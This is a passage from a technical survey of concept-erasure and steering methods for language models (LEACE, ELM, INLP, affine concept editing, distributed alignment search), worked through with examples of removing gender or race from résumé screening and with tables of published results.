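Rathi and Radford used the labels only to filter training data, not to fit an eraser. For erasure, the method would suit topics with clear features in an autoencoder. They warn that small models may lack suitable features for harder subjects.

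### Token scores from coarse labels

They also tested whether training the classifier required token-level labels. A language model labelled whole documents or sentences as medical or not, and each token received the label of its document or sentence. Probes trained on these labels were only slightly worse at reproducing the autoencoder's token labels. They were also somewhat worse as filters for training data, and the gap grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered data.

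This works because the errors partly cancel. "The" occurs in medical and other documents alike, so the probe cannot learn to classify it as medical in general. "Catheter" gets a high score because it occurs almost only in medical documents. In a related test, Rathi and Radford trained a strong token-level classifier (the student) on labels from a weaker one (the teacher). The student became more accurate than the teacher, but when they used document-level classifiers, it did worse.

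The same approach could score every token of a résumé for gender. "Maria" and "she" would score high, but so might "team", if its hidden state reflects the earlier words. The score would measure how easily the probe can read Maria's gender at "team", which doesn't determine whether the word should be labelled female.

Using such scores as labels for an eraser would also be circular. An employer who fitted LEACE to them would be trying to remove what the probe had already found, and any trace the probe had missed would distort the labels. The probe must be trained on each applicant's recorded gender, so the employer could fit LEACE to those records directly.

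### ELM: comparing an expert with a novice

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) presents ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) as a way to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. ELM needs no token-level labels. Marks, who with Karvonen made the claim about missing labels, also worked on ELM.

The method starts with a collection of texts about the subject. It runs the original model on each text three times: as it stands, after a prompt that says the writer is an expert on the subject, and after one that says the writer is a novice. At each position, this gives three probabilities for every possible next token *x*. ELM combines them into a target:

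P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

The number *η* controls the strength of the edit. Suppose the text so far is "Harry's school is called" and only two words can follow. The original model gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.8 and "Eton" 0.2. With the expert prompt the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and with the novice prompt 0.3 and 0.7. For *η* = 1, the formula gives "Hogwarts" 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.27 and "Eton" 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 gives target probabilities of 0.16 for "Hogwarts" and 0.84 for "Eton".

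At a position where the expert and the novice would write the same thing, the ratio is 1 for every word and the target equals the original prediction. The comparison therefore serves as a graded token-level label that shows where the text depends on expert knowledge.

But Gandikota and colleagues set *η* to 500 in most of the experiments. At that setting, if one word's ratio is only 1% higher than another's, its probability is multiplied by a factor about 145 times as large. The formula puts almost all the probability on the word with the highest ratio, even if the original model gave that word a low probability. This may be one reason the edited models' text on erased subjects sometimes makes little sense.

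To teach the model these targets, they train small additional weight matrices in a few early layers. A second part of the training preserves the model's predictions on unrelated text. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, about the same as guessing. For smaller models, a third part trains the model on fluent text generated from the target probabilities.

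ELM still needs somebody to separate texts about the subject to be erased from texts about what the model should retain. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 excerpts of up to 700 characters for biosecurity and 3,000 for Harry Potter. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly before and after the edit. A model that guessed at random would get about 25% right.

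| Model | Erased subject | Questions on the subject | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | biosecurity | 64.4 → 29.7 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Llama3-8B | biosecurity | 71.2 → 33.3 | 62.1 → 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | biosecurity | 82.7 → 33.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |
| Llama3-70B | biosecurity | 82.4 → 33.7 | 77.7 → 75.2 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | Harry Potter | 66.4 → 38.3 | 47.0 → 45.3 |

Most of the models lost little general knowledge, though accuracy also fell somewhat on harmless subjects related to the erased ones. On Harry Potter, two earlier methods left accuracy at 51.0% and 58.6%.

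ELM changes the weights to make the model write like someone who does not know the subject, whereas linear guardedness concerns what a linear probe can read from the hidden states. Linear probes on the edited Zephyr's hidden states did close to chance on the questions at every layer, so the answers were no longer easy to read there. But ELM comes with no proof of this, and the topic may still be readable even if the answers are not.

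The topic can probably still be predicted from the hidden states. As part of the training for fluency, the smaller models learned to respond to questions on the erased subject by saying that it was harmful and suggesting something more fun. To do this, a model has to distinguish such questions from others, which it could not do if its hidden states were guarded against every predictor of the topic.

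An employer also could not erase gender by changing ELM's two prompts to "the applicant is a woman" and "the applicant is a man". Training the model towards the second prompt would make it write about Maria as if she were a man. The employer wants both prompts to lead to the same assessment, while words such as "she" and "he" still differ. ELM's formula moves predictions from one prompt towards the other, and has no term that would make the assessments equal.

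## One label for a whole text, copied to every token

The easiest way for an employer to label every token in a résumé is to copy the applicant's recorded gender to each one, as a broadcast label. The theorem in *LEACE* covers broadcast labels like any others. The derivations and invented examples below apply the theorem to these labels and do not come from the paper.

### What the edit guarantees

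After the edit, the token vectors from women's résumés have the same mean as those from men's. For a token drawn at random from the whole collection, a linear probe on the edited vector can't predict the applicant's gender better than a constant guess.

If all the résumés have the same number of tokens, the employer could instead average each résumé's token vectors and fit LEACE to the averages. The difference in means *δ* would be the same, because the average of the résumé averages equals the average over all tokens. Averaging the vectors before or after an affine edit also gives the same result. So either fit guards both the résumé averages and the full collection of tokens.

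If the résumés differ in length, longer ones count for more in the fit on tokens. Suppose one woman's résumé has 100 tokens that average 1 and another woman's has 300 tokens that average 3. The mean over all 400 tokens is 2.5, but the mean of the two résumés' averages is 2. Dividing each token's weight by the length of its résumé removes this discrepancy.

The two fits still differ in the covariance matrix Σ, and therefore in their side effects. Averaging cancels much of the variation within a text, such as the differences between nouns and verbs. Suppose the résumé averages have mean 0, Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and *δ* = (1, 0), as in the earlier example. LEACE fitted to them subtracts *x₁ − x₂/2* from the first number. Suppose the second number also varies from token to token within each résumé, with a variance of 8. LEACE fitted to tokens subtracts only *x₁ − x₂/10*, because the second number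 now predicts the first much less accurately. When applied to single tokens, the edit fitted on averages has a mean squared change of 3.5, compared with 1.9 for the edit fitted on tokens. For an employer who wants to edit tokens, fitting on tokens is therefore better, even if the labels describe whole texts.

### Errors that do no harm

Some wrong labels make no difference to LEACE. Suppose 20% of the résumés marked "female" are really men's and 10% of those marked "male" are really women's, and the mistakes have nothing to do with what the résumés contain. The mean for "female" is then 0.8 times the women's mean plus 0.2 times the men's, and the mean for "male" is 0.1 times the women's plus 0.9 times the men's. Subtracting one from the other gives 0.7*δ*. In general, if the two shares of wrong labels are *α* and *β*, the difference in means becomes

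(1 − α − β) · δ

The factor cancels in LEACE's formula, even if it is negative, and Σ doesn't depend on the labels. With unlimited data, LEACE would therefore find the same edit as with perfect labels, unless *α + β* = 1, in which case the labels contain no information about gender.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, use the same identity to train fair classifiers when the records of people's gender or race are unreliable. To keep the true gap between two groups within *τ*, they must keep the gap measured with the unreliable records within *τ*(1 − *α* − *β*), which requires estimating the error rates. LEACE needs no such estimate because it aims for a gap of zero, which is still zero when multiplied by 1 − *α* − *β*.

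Wrong labels require more data, as Lamy and colleagues also note for their method, because they shrink the difference in means but not the random error in estimating it. If the difference shrinks to 0.7 times its true size, the employer needs about 1/0.7² ≈ 2 times as many résumés for the same relative precision. Adding tokens from the same résumés helps less, since 400 tokens from one résumé share a label and much of their content.

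This tolerance comes from using means. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that flipping labels at random does not change a classifier built from the difference in means. It also cites a proof that on some data sets, any nonzero rate of random flips can reduce logistic regression to guessing. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, makes such classifiers robust again. INLP trains a new classifier in every round, so it may not tolerate wrong labels as well as LEACE does.

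The argument also requires the recorded label to be independent of the vector among tokens with the same true label. Broadcast labels usually break this condition if the concept is a property of single words. Suppose the concept is praise, and a collection's positive film reviews are mostly about comedies and its negative ones about horror films. The label "positive" is wrong for "the", which praises nothing. But the hidden state of "the" can reflect the words before it, so it differs between reviews of comedies and reviews of horror films. The wrongly labelled tokens therefore differ systematically from other tokens that express no praise. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, a 2016 paper, studies this harder kind of error, where the chance of a wrong label depends on the example.

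### When the topic outweighs the concept

Suppose each token's vector has two numbers, each with independent random noise of variance 1, and half of the tokens come from positive reviews. In a positive review, one token in ten is a word of praise, which adds 5 to that token's first number, and the topic adds 1 to every token's second number. Tokens in negative reviews have a mean of (0, 0).

The mean for positive reviews is (0.5, 1), so *δ* = (0.5, 1). This direction is 63° from the first axis, which represents praise. The topic affects ten times as many tokens as praise does, and its effect on each is a fifth as large, so it contributes twice as much to *δ*.

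The covariance matrix over all tokens is [[2.1875, 0.125], [0.125, 1.25]]. Apart from a constant, LEACE's formula gives

r(x) = x − (0.5, 1) · (4x₁ + 17x₂)/19

This edit puts all the vectors on one line, where a vector's position depends only on *x₁ − x₂/2*. The table gives the mean of this quantity for each kind of token.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Mean vector before the edit | Mean of x₁ − x₂/2 |
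|---|---|---|---|
| Words of praise | 5% | (5, 1) | 4.5 |
| Other words in positive reviews | 45% | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
| Words in negative reviews | 50% | (0, 0) | 0 |

The tokens of positive reviews average 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, the same as those of negative reviews, so the guarantee holds. But words of praise are still far from other words. Within positive reviews, the difference between them was (5, 0) before the edit and is about (4.47, −1.05) after it, which is 92% as long. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of word apart, with a cutoff halfway between them, would classify 98.7% of each correctly, compared with 99.4% before the edit. An attention head that gives more weight to tokens with high values could still detect a positive review.

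The edit damages the topic more. It shrinks a shift of 1 along the second axis to 0.11 and adds a shift of −0.45 along the first.

Token-level labels would help here. If annotators had marked the words of praise, LEACE would have reduced their difference on the first axis from 5 to 0.04. But it would also have added a difference of about 0.5 on the second axis, because all the marked words come from positive reviews and so share those reviews' topic.

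Rarity alone does not cause this failure. Without the topic shift, *δ* would be (0.5, 0) and LEACE would set the first number to a constant, even though nine in ten of the tokens labelled "positive" express no praise. Rarity matters because it lets other differences dominate *δ*. The angle between *δ* and the praise axis would be only 22° if half of the tokens in positive reviews expressed praise, but 87° if one in a hundred did.

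The same arithmetic applies to gender on a résumé, even though the broadcast label correctly records the person's gender. If many of the women in the collection are nurses and few of the men are, every token in the nurses' résumés may carry some information about nursing, while only a few tokens are words like "Maria" and "she". LEACE could then remove much of the information about nursing and still leave "she" easy to tell from "he".

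If the employer also has a record of each applicant's profession, it can calculate the difference in means within each profession and average the results. This requires a second label per résumé but no token labels. In the film review example, comparing only reviews of the same kind of film would give *δ* = (0.5, 0). The remedy works only for recorded attributes, and it gives up the guarantee for the whole collection, because a probe could still predict gender from profession.

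### Positions that disagree

The strength of a concept in a decoder can also depend on the token's position. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a small neural network had to identify which of several steered language models had written a text. Its accuracy was close to chance at the earliest tokens but much higher at later ones, where it approached the accuracy of a majority vote over all tokens.

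An edit that sends *δ* to zero also sends 2*δ* and *δ*/10 to zero, so it still works when the difference varies only in strength across positions. The problem arises when the direction changes. Suppose women's vectors differ from men's by (1, 0) at one position and by (0, 1) at another, with the same noise everywhere. The average difference is (0.5, 0.5). Removing it leaves differences of (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), each 71% as long as the original.

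Opposite effects of equal size cancel in the average, as they did with pooled vectors, and LEACE then leaves the token vectors unchanged. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation is almost as bad. Effects of +1 and −0.9 average 0.05. In theory this is enough for LEACE to remove the whole axis, but a topic shift of only 0.1 in another direction would pull *δ* 63° away from that axis, as in the example with film reviews.

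Fitting a separate edit for each position avoids these problems if the positions correspond from one text to the next, as they do in a closing instruction shared by every prompt. Positions in the résumés don't correspond, since the 37th token may be part of a name in one and part of a date in another. Each edit is also fitted on only one vector per résumé, and attention may still recombine information the edits leave behind.

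An employer who has every applicant's gender on file might consider using the version of LEACE that takes the label as input while the model runs. With broadcast labels and equal numbers of women and men, it would subtract half of *δ* from every token of Maria's résumé and add half of *δ* to every token of Mark's. But in a decoder, the tokens before the first name have identical hidden states in both résumés. The edit would make them differ by *δ*, adding gender information to hidden states that had none.

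EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, warns of a similar effect in a blog post about this version. The edit removes the information a linear probe can detect, but it can make the concept easier for a nonlinear predictor to extract. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI suspects that the method is most useful with a model whose weights are fixed, since such a model can't learn to use this nonlinear information.

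### Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept

Contrastive pairs, two versions of a text that differ only in the concept, also keep the topic out of *δ*. For gender, one can swap "Maria" for "Mark" and "she" for "he" in an accountant's résumé. Everything the two versions share, including the profession, cancels in the difference. Tokens before the first swap contribute exactly zero in a decoder, which shortens *δ* but doesn't change its direction. If one could replace praise with criticism in each film review and change nothing else, *δ* would lie on the praise axis. Karvonen and Marks, who average over all token positions, take their directions from synthetic prompts with swapped demographic signals.

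Contrastive pairs need no token-level labels, but somebody has to write them, which is hardly possible for some concepts. Changing a nurse's résumé into an accountant's, for example, means changing most of its content. A rewrite can also alter more than intended. If "Maria" is one token and its replacement is three, every later token shifts by two positions, and the difference in means may then partly reflect position.

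The guarantee also changes, because LEACE makes the means equal only on the distribution that supplied the pairs, where women and men have the same jobs. In real résumés their jobs differ, so a linear probe may still predict gender from the traces of profession that the edit leaves. The employer may want this, since the screener should still be able to identify a nurse's résumé. But to prevent any linear probe from predicting gender from real résumés, the employer has to fit on real résumés and accept the damage to information about professions.

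*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a way to match tokens when the texts do not come in pairs. The method collects the hidden states of all tokens from a positive and a negative set of prompts and responses. It matches each positive hidden state to the nearest negative one by angle and takes the difference. The idea is that each state reflects both its own token and the context, so subtracting a close match should cancel much of what is unrelated to the concept. The method's later steps then use these differences. The search may favour negative tokens that also resemble the positive one in the concept itself, which would make the differences too small.

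### Which tokens to fit on

If a few tokens carry most of the concept, one can fit on only those tokens. According to *DISCO* (2025), the usual choice is the last token, because its hidden state has the whole text as context. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from steering, in which researchers add a concept's direction to a model's hidden states to bring out the concept in its output.

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) made the largest comparison, in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, such as a fear of marriage, expertise in an academic field or a mood. For each concept, they used 400 prompts that asked for the model's thoughts on a general statement. Half began with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". They then used an algorithm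 to look for a direction that separated the hidden states of the two halves.

All the prompts ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The researchers fitted the direction on one of these tokens at a time. They also tried using, at each layer, the token that attended most to the prefix. The table gives the percentage of concepts that they steered successfully.

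| Token used for the fit | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

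All four tokens come after the whole prompt, so each could in principle carry the same information about it. But moving the fit by one token reduced the success rate for fears from 74.5% to 9.3%. The best token for fears was also the worst for moods. Simpler ways of finding the direction, including the difference in means, produced a similar pattern. The table doesn't include an average over all tokens, so it can't show how a fit on broadcast labels would compare.

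Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried choosing the token whose hidden state changed most when they added the prefix. This helped less than choosing by attention. They suspect that some of the change was unrelated to the concept and came, for example, from the prefix shifting the positions of later tokens.

They then questioned the labels. Earlier methods give every prompt with a prefix the label 1, but a prefix telling the model to act as someone who is afraid of snakes should affect its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" more than its answer to "What color is the sky?". When they replaced the 1 with the amount of attention that the chosen token paid to the prefix, the share of concepts they could steer rose above 90%. These graded labels require no annotation, since the model computes attention anyway.

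An eraser could use such labels too. *LEACE* extends its method to numerical labels, although the guarantee then covers only linear regression with squared error. For résumés, one would first have to decide which tokens to treat as the prefix. Attention to "Maria" and "she" might work, but it would miss less obvious clues, such as a college.

Some experiments compare averaging over all tokens with using only the last token. *EPSVec* (2026) generates artificial data that imitates a private data set, by steering a model with a vector computed from the real texts. On IMDb film reviews, at one level of privacy, averaging scored 72.3 and the last token 66.5 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles real text. The last token did slightly better on accuracy with BERT. At a stricter level of privacy, averaging did better on both measures. In *Language Steering for Multilingual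 In-Context Learning* (2026), averaging also worked better than the last token for steering a model between languages. The paper's explanation is that the last token is sensitive to its position and to punctuation, whereas information about the language is spread over the whole text.

These cases favour averaging. Almost every word of a French text is French, so the concept is not rare. When the aim is to imitate a whole data set, the vector should capture its topics and style, so they can't contaminate it. Gender on a résumé has neither advantage, because few of the words indicate gender and the résumé's topics and style are not part of the concept.

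A particular token must also be chosen carefully. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for a direction that represents whether a model takes a prompt to be a test. The researchers first read the hidden state at a fixed position in each prompt, but that position often held padding or the end-of-text marker. They switched to the closing parenthesis after the multiple-choice answer and adjusted the position for each model.

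The last token can also be the wrong one to edit. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) examines an earlier method that removes concepts from image generators by changing only the last token of a phrase. This works for "Van Gogh" but fails for "cassette player" and "golf ball", where the first word carries most of the meaning. Changing all the tokens in the phrase gave better results.

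Success at steering is weak evidence about erasure, even with well-chosen tokens. In another blog post, EleutherAI considers the case where the labels are noisy or the model uses a concept that only correlates with the labelled one. If the model uses a linear predictor for its own concept, and that predictor would also do better than a constant guess on the labels, then moving a vector along the difference in means always moves the predictor's output the right way, and no other direction has a better worst case.

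In the film review example, a predictor that depends only on the praise axis meets this condition. Moving a vector one unit along *δ* raises the predictor's output by 0.45, so a large enough step would steer the model towards praise. But LEACE, fitted with the same labels and the same *δ*, leaves 92% of the difference between words of praise and other words. A direction with some component along the concept is enough for steering, but erasing the concept from single tokens requires a close match.

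## Erasing a concept while the model generates

To keep Maria's gender out of the letter as well as the decision, the employer would have to edit hidden states while the decoder runs. Researchers have tried this without labelling individual tokens, and their methods differ mainly in how many hidden states they edit. One group edited the final hidden state at each step, another edited one token's hidden state at a middle layer, and Karvonen and Marks edited the hidden states of every token at every layer.

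### Autoregressive INLP

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, adapted INLP to text generation. They used the small version of GPT-2, which has 768 numbers in each hidden state. At every step, their method multiplies the last token's final hidden state *h* by a projection matrix *P* before the model computes its logits:

p̂(w) ∝ exp(e(w) · Ph)

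Here *e(w)* is the row of the output matrix for the word *w*. The edit does not change any earlier layer or the stored keys and values.

Finding *P* required hidden states labeled for gender or, in separate experiments, religion. The labels came from word lists. A sentence containing words such as "his" counted as male, and sentences with words from more than one class were excluded. A three-class classifier trained only on templates like "The woman worked as" was right on 91.4% of new templates but only 53.6% of natural text. Adding natural sentences and parts of sentences to the training data raised accuracy on natural text to 63.7%.

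Using parts of sentences also makes the method similar to using broadcast labels. GPT-2's hidden state for "a" is the same in "She managed a" as in "She managed a team of six", so giving the shorter text the full sentence's label amounts to copying that label to the token "a".

Projecting at every step damages the text, so Liang and colleagues mixed the edited prediction with the original one:

p(w) = α · p̂(w) + (1 − α) · p_original(w)

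They either fixed *α* in advance or computed it at each step from the likely next words. To compute it, they first found the main directions in which the GloVe embeddings of pairs such as "he" and "she" differ, then listed the words that lie furthest along those directions, including "captain" and "midwife". Each listed word has a score *q(w)* for how far along it lies. At each step, *α* is the average of *q(w)* over the listed words that are among the model's most likely next words, weighted by their probabilities.

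The printed formula for *α* averages over the sensitive words alone, which differs slightly from the paper's description of *α* as a summary of how many of the likely next words are sensitive. If "midwife" has a score of 0.8 and is the only sensitive candidate, *α* is 0.8 even if the word's probability is 1%.

Any *α* below 1 also keeps some of the original bias. Suppose GPT-2 gives "nurse" a probability of 0.30 in a text about a woman and 0.10 in the same text about a man, and the projection makes both 0.20. With *α* = 0.7, the mixture gives 0.23 and 0.17, so 30% of the gap remains.

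The table shows results for religion on StereoSet, a benchmark that offers stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated continuations. The language score measures how often the model prefers a meaningful continuation to an unrelated one. The stereotype score measures how often it prefers the stereotyped continuation to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal.

| Method | Language score | Stereotype score |
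|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no edit | 88.46 | 58.02 |
| INLP at every step, *P* trained for 30 epochs | 82.83 | 55.91 |
| Weighted version, 30 epochs | 89.13 | 54.57 |
| INLP at every step, *P* trained for 15 epochs | 86.64 | 50.16 |
| Weighted version, 15 epochs | 88.55 | 49.98 |

The weighted version kept the model's language ability almost intact. The plain version scored worse on both language and fairness after the full training than after half of it, so the extra damage to its language score didn't make it fairer. On gender, the weighted version achieved much less, lowering the stereotype score from 62.67 to 60.56 at best. Human judges rated the fairness of generated sentences about religious groups from 1 to 5, giving GPT-2 an average of 3.93 and the edited model 4.00.

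Liang and colleagues also noticed that once the edit had changed the first sensitive word in a text, the rest was much less biased even without further editing. This makes sense for a decoder, since each word it generates becomes part of its input. This effect doesn't help with a résumé, where the words that reveal gender are already in the prompt.

### Moving every token to a neutral value

Karvonen and Marks edit much more of the model, but along only two directions at each layer, one for race and one for gender. They find these directions with prompts from an earlier study of discrimination, for which a language model wrote 116 short scenarios about hiring, credit and other decisions. Each scenario has versions that differ in the person's race or gender. They use the following procedure for each layer and each attribute.

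1. Run the model on the prompts and average the hidden states over all tokens, separately for the two groups.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get *δ*.
3. Divide each number in *δ* by the standard deviation of that number over the hidden states, and rescale the result to length 1. Call this direction *u*.
4. Compute how far along *u* each group's average lies, and take the midpoint *b*.

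When the model runs on a new prompt, the edit replaces every hidden state *h* with

h − (h · u − b) u

so that every token ends up at the same point along *u*. This last step is affine concept editing (ACE), which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose proposed. The method needs only broadcast labels, and the prompts are contrastive pairs, which keep the topic mostly out of *δ*.

A simpler edit would set the component along *u* to 0 instead of *b*. In preliminary tests this worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect this is related to Gemma-3's exceptionally large hidden states.

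The geometry makes this plausible. Suppose the average hidden state has a length of 10,000 and is at an angle of 89° to *u*, so its component along *u* is about 175. If the two groups lie at 174 and 176, setting the component to 0 moves every token by about 175 in the same direction, at every layer. Moving to the midpoint only removes each token's deviation from 175. Both edits give every token the same value along *u*, so a linear probe learns nothing from that direction, but setting the component to 0 also gives the next layer vectors far from any it received in training.

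### The hiring tests

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on 111 real résumés of people in information technology. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested the candidate was Black or white and female or male, and asked the model whether to interview the person. They measured bias as the difference between two groups in the share of "yes" answers. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and they averaged the results over the four.

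When the prompts had little other context, the four open models the researchers tested had racial gaps of less than about 2 points. They then made the prompts more realistic by adding text from the careers pages of companies such as Meta and General Motors, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points in some models, always in favour of Black candidates and women. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The edit requires access to the hidden states, so it was possible only on the open models. With it, all gaps were below 2.5 points and most were below 1.

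In another test, they removed the names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. The models again favoured the Black candidates. The edit again removed most of the gap, even though the directions came from prompts that signalled race in other ways.

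The colleges may also differ in prestige or in the subjects they are known for. Karvonen and Marks argue that race is the main cause, since an edit aimed at race reduced the gap. But this conclusion depends on the edit affecting only race, and the college test is itself part of the evidence that the edit works on indirect signs of race. An edit along a direction unrelated to race would have been a useful control.

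The table shows side effects on MMLU scores and on the percentage of candidates the model accepted, before and after the edit.

| Model | MMLU | Accepted, simple prompts | Accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 → 79.82 | 86.9 → 85.5 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67 → 75.19 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29 → 76.18 | 92.8 → 94.6 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
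| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19 → 69.48 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

MMLU scores fall by between 0.10 points (Mistral) and 3.71 points (Gemma-3 12B). These drops are small compared with the damage from erasing part of speech in Pythia and LLaMA, but very few MMLU questions depend on race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates under realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias. For Gemma-3 12B, this can't be the whole explanation. Closing a 12-point gap by raising one half of the candidates to the level of the other half adds 6 points to the average. Closing both a racial gap and a gender gap of that size this way would add 12 points, but the acceptance rate rose by 13.5. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

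### How much of the difference remains

The theorem in *LEACE* lets us check any such edit by testing whether it sends *δ* to zero. The edit by Karvonen and Marks, as printed, generally fails this test because it removes only the component along *u*, and dividing by the standard deviations in step 3 makes *u* differ from the direction of *δ*.

Suppose *δ* = (1, 1), and the two numbers in each vector are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 4. Dividing *δ* by the standard deviations gives the direction (1, 0.25). Removing each vector's component along this direction leaves a difference in means of about (−0.18, 0.71), which is 51% as long as *δ*, so the edit doesn't achieve linear guardedness.

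The edit reduces the distance by which the best linear probe can separate the two means from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.19. The remaining difference is hard for a linear probe to detect because it lies mostly along the second number, which varies a lot for other reasons. The scaling concentrates the edit on the numbers in which the groups are easiest to tell apart, which may be why the method works so well in practice despite failing the theorem's condition. However, a résumé has hundreds of tokens, and weak traces in many of them can add up.

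The guarantee would cost nothing extra. One could divide the hidden states themselves by the standard deviations, remove the component along the scaled *δ*, and then multiply by the standard deviations again. In terms of the original vectors, this gives

x − δ · (Σᵢ δᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ²) / (Σᵢ δᵢ²/σᵢ²)

which is LEACE's formula with all correlations between the numbers set to zero. It makes the means equal whether or not the numbers are in fact uncorrelated. In the example, both edits have a mean squared change of 1.88, so this one removes the whole difference in means for the same amount of disturbance.

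Editing race and gender together causes a smaller problem. The printed formula subtracts both components at once, which moves a hidden state to the neutral point for both only if the two directions are perpendicular. If their dot product is 0.2, the edited state misses the neutral point for race by a fifth of its original distance from the neutral point for gender, with the opposite sign. Erasing one concept first, then fitting and erasing the second on the edited states, would avoid this.

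The same question arises between layers. Karvonen and Marks describe their steps for a single layer and don't mention fitting each layer's edit after applying the edits to earlier layers, as concept scrubbing does. If they fitted every edit on the unedited model, the edits to later layers may use a slightly wrong midpoint as well as a wrong direction.

### A learned subspace for race

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, searched for the part of a hidden state that affects the model's decision. Their main model was Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. They wrote short profiles of applicants for university places and jobs, each with a name that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or white person, and had the model answer yes or no.

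The search, called distributed alignment search, uses pairs of prompts. Suppose one is about Connor and the other about Lakesha, with different qualifications. The researchers first put Lakesha's name into Connor's profile and record the model's answer. They then run Connor's original prompt, but replace part of the last token's hidden state at one layer with the same part from Lakesha's prompt:

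h_new = (I − P) h_Connor + P h_Lakesha

*P* projects onto a subspace, and training adjusts *P* to make the answers match those from swapping the names. At the best layers, they matched on 84% to 85% of new pairs.

This training needs no labels for tokens or for race, because the model's own answers to the swapped prompts are the targets. But for the same reason, the subspace may contain anything about a name that affects the decision, including gender. It is also large, since 500 dimensions worked best for Gemma.

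To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of the hidden state inside the subspace with its average over applicants of all races, or set it to zero. To measure bias, they ran each profile with a name from each of the four groups, counted yes as 1 and no as 0, and took the standard deviation of the four answers. The bias score is the average of these standard deviations over all profiles, times 100. It is 0 if race never changes an answer and 50 if every profile gets two yeses and two noes. The other columns give the percentage of applicants accepted.

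| Task and edit | Bias score | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 13.54 | 58.00 | 49.75 | 51.75 | 62.00 |
| Admissions, averaged | 5.75 | 59.50 | 62.75 | 61.75 | 57.50 |
| Admissions, set to zero | 2.60 | 61.25 | 63.75 | 64.50 | 62.25 |
| Hiring, no edit | 8.55 | 63.75 | 62.00 | 62.25 | 69.50 |
| Hiring, averaged | 5.31 | 66.00 | 67.50 | 67.25 | 66.00 |
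| Hiring, set to zero | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Averaging reduced the bias score by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Setting the subspace to zero gave a perfect score in hiring because Gemma rejected everyone. Zeroing 500 random dimensions had the same result in both tasks. As with Gemma-3, moving hidden states to a typical value is safer than moving them to zero. A bias score is also of little use without the acceptance rate.

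The subspace fitted on admissions transferred well to hiring, where averaging it reduced the score from 7.28 to 2.67 and changed the acceptance rate by only 4 points. It failed to transfer when the researchers changed the profile from running text to a bulleted list, and the acceptance rate dropped from 41% to 4%. However, the prompts also differed in the university they described, which accepts 1% of applicants in the running text and 20% in the list. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, averaging the learned subspace worked about as well as averaging the whole hidden state.

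The second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, was harder to correct. Averaging reduced its bias by 32% in admissions but didn't work in hiring, and its subspace transferred even less well.

### Why the two results differ

Karvonen and Marks appear to have removed nearly all of the bias, and Nguyen and Tan about half. Part of this difference comes from how they measured bias. Karvonen and Marks compare acceptance rates, where changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that, among 100 résumés, the name Maria turns five rejections into interviews and five interviews into rejections. The gap in acceptance rates is zero, although the name changed ten decisions. Nguyen and Tan's score would count all ten.

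The two studies' results are closer when compared by acceptance rates. In hiring, averaging the subspace cut the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates from 7.5 points to 1.5, which would count as a success by the other study's standard. In admissions, the Black–white gap shrank from 12.25 points to 5.25 but reversed, so Gemma now favoured Black applicants.

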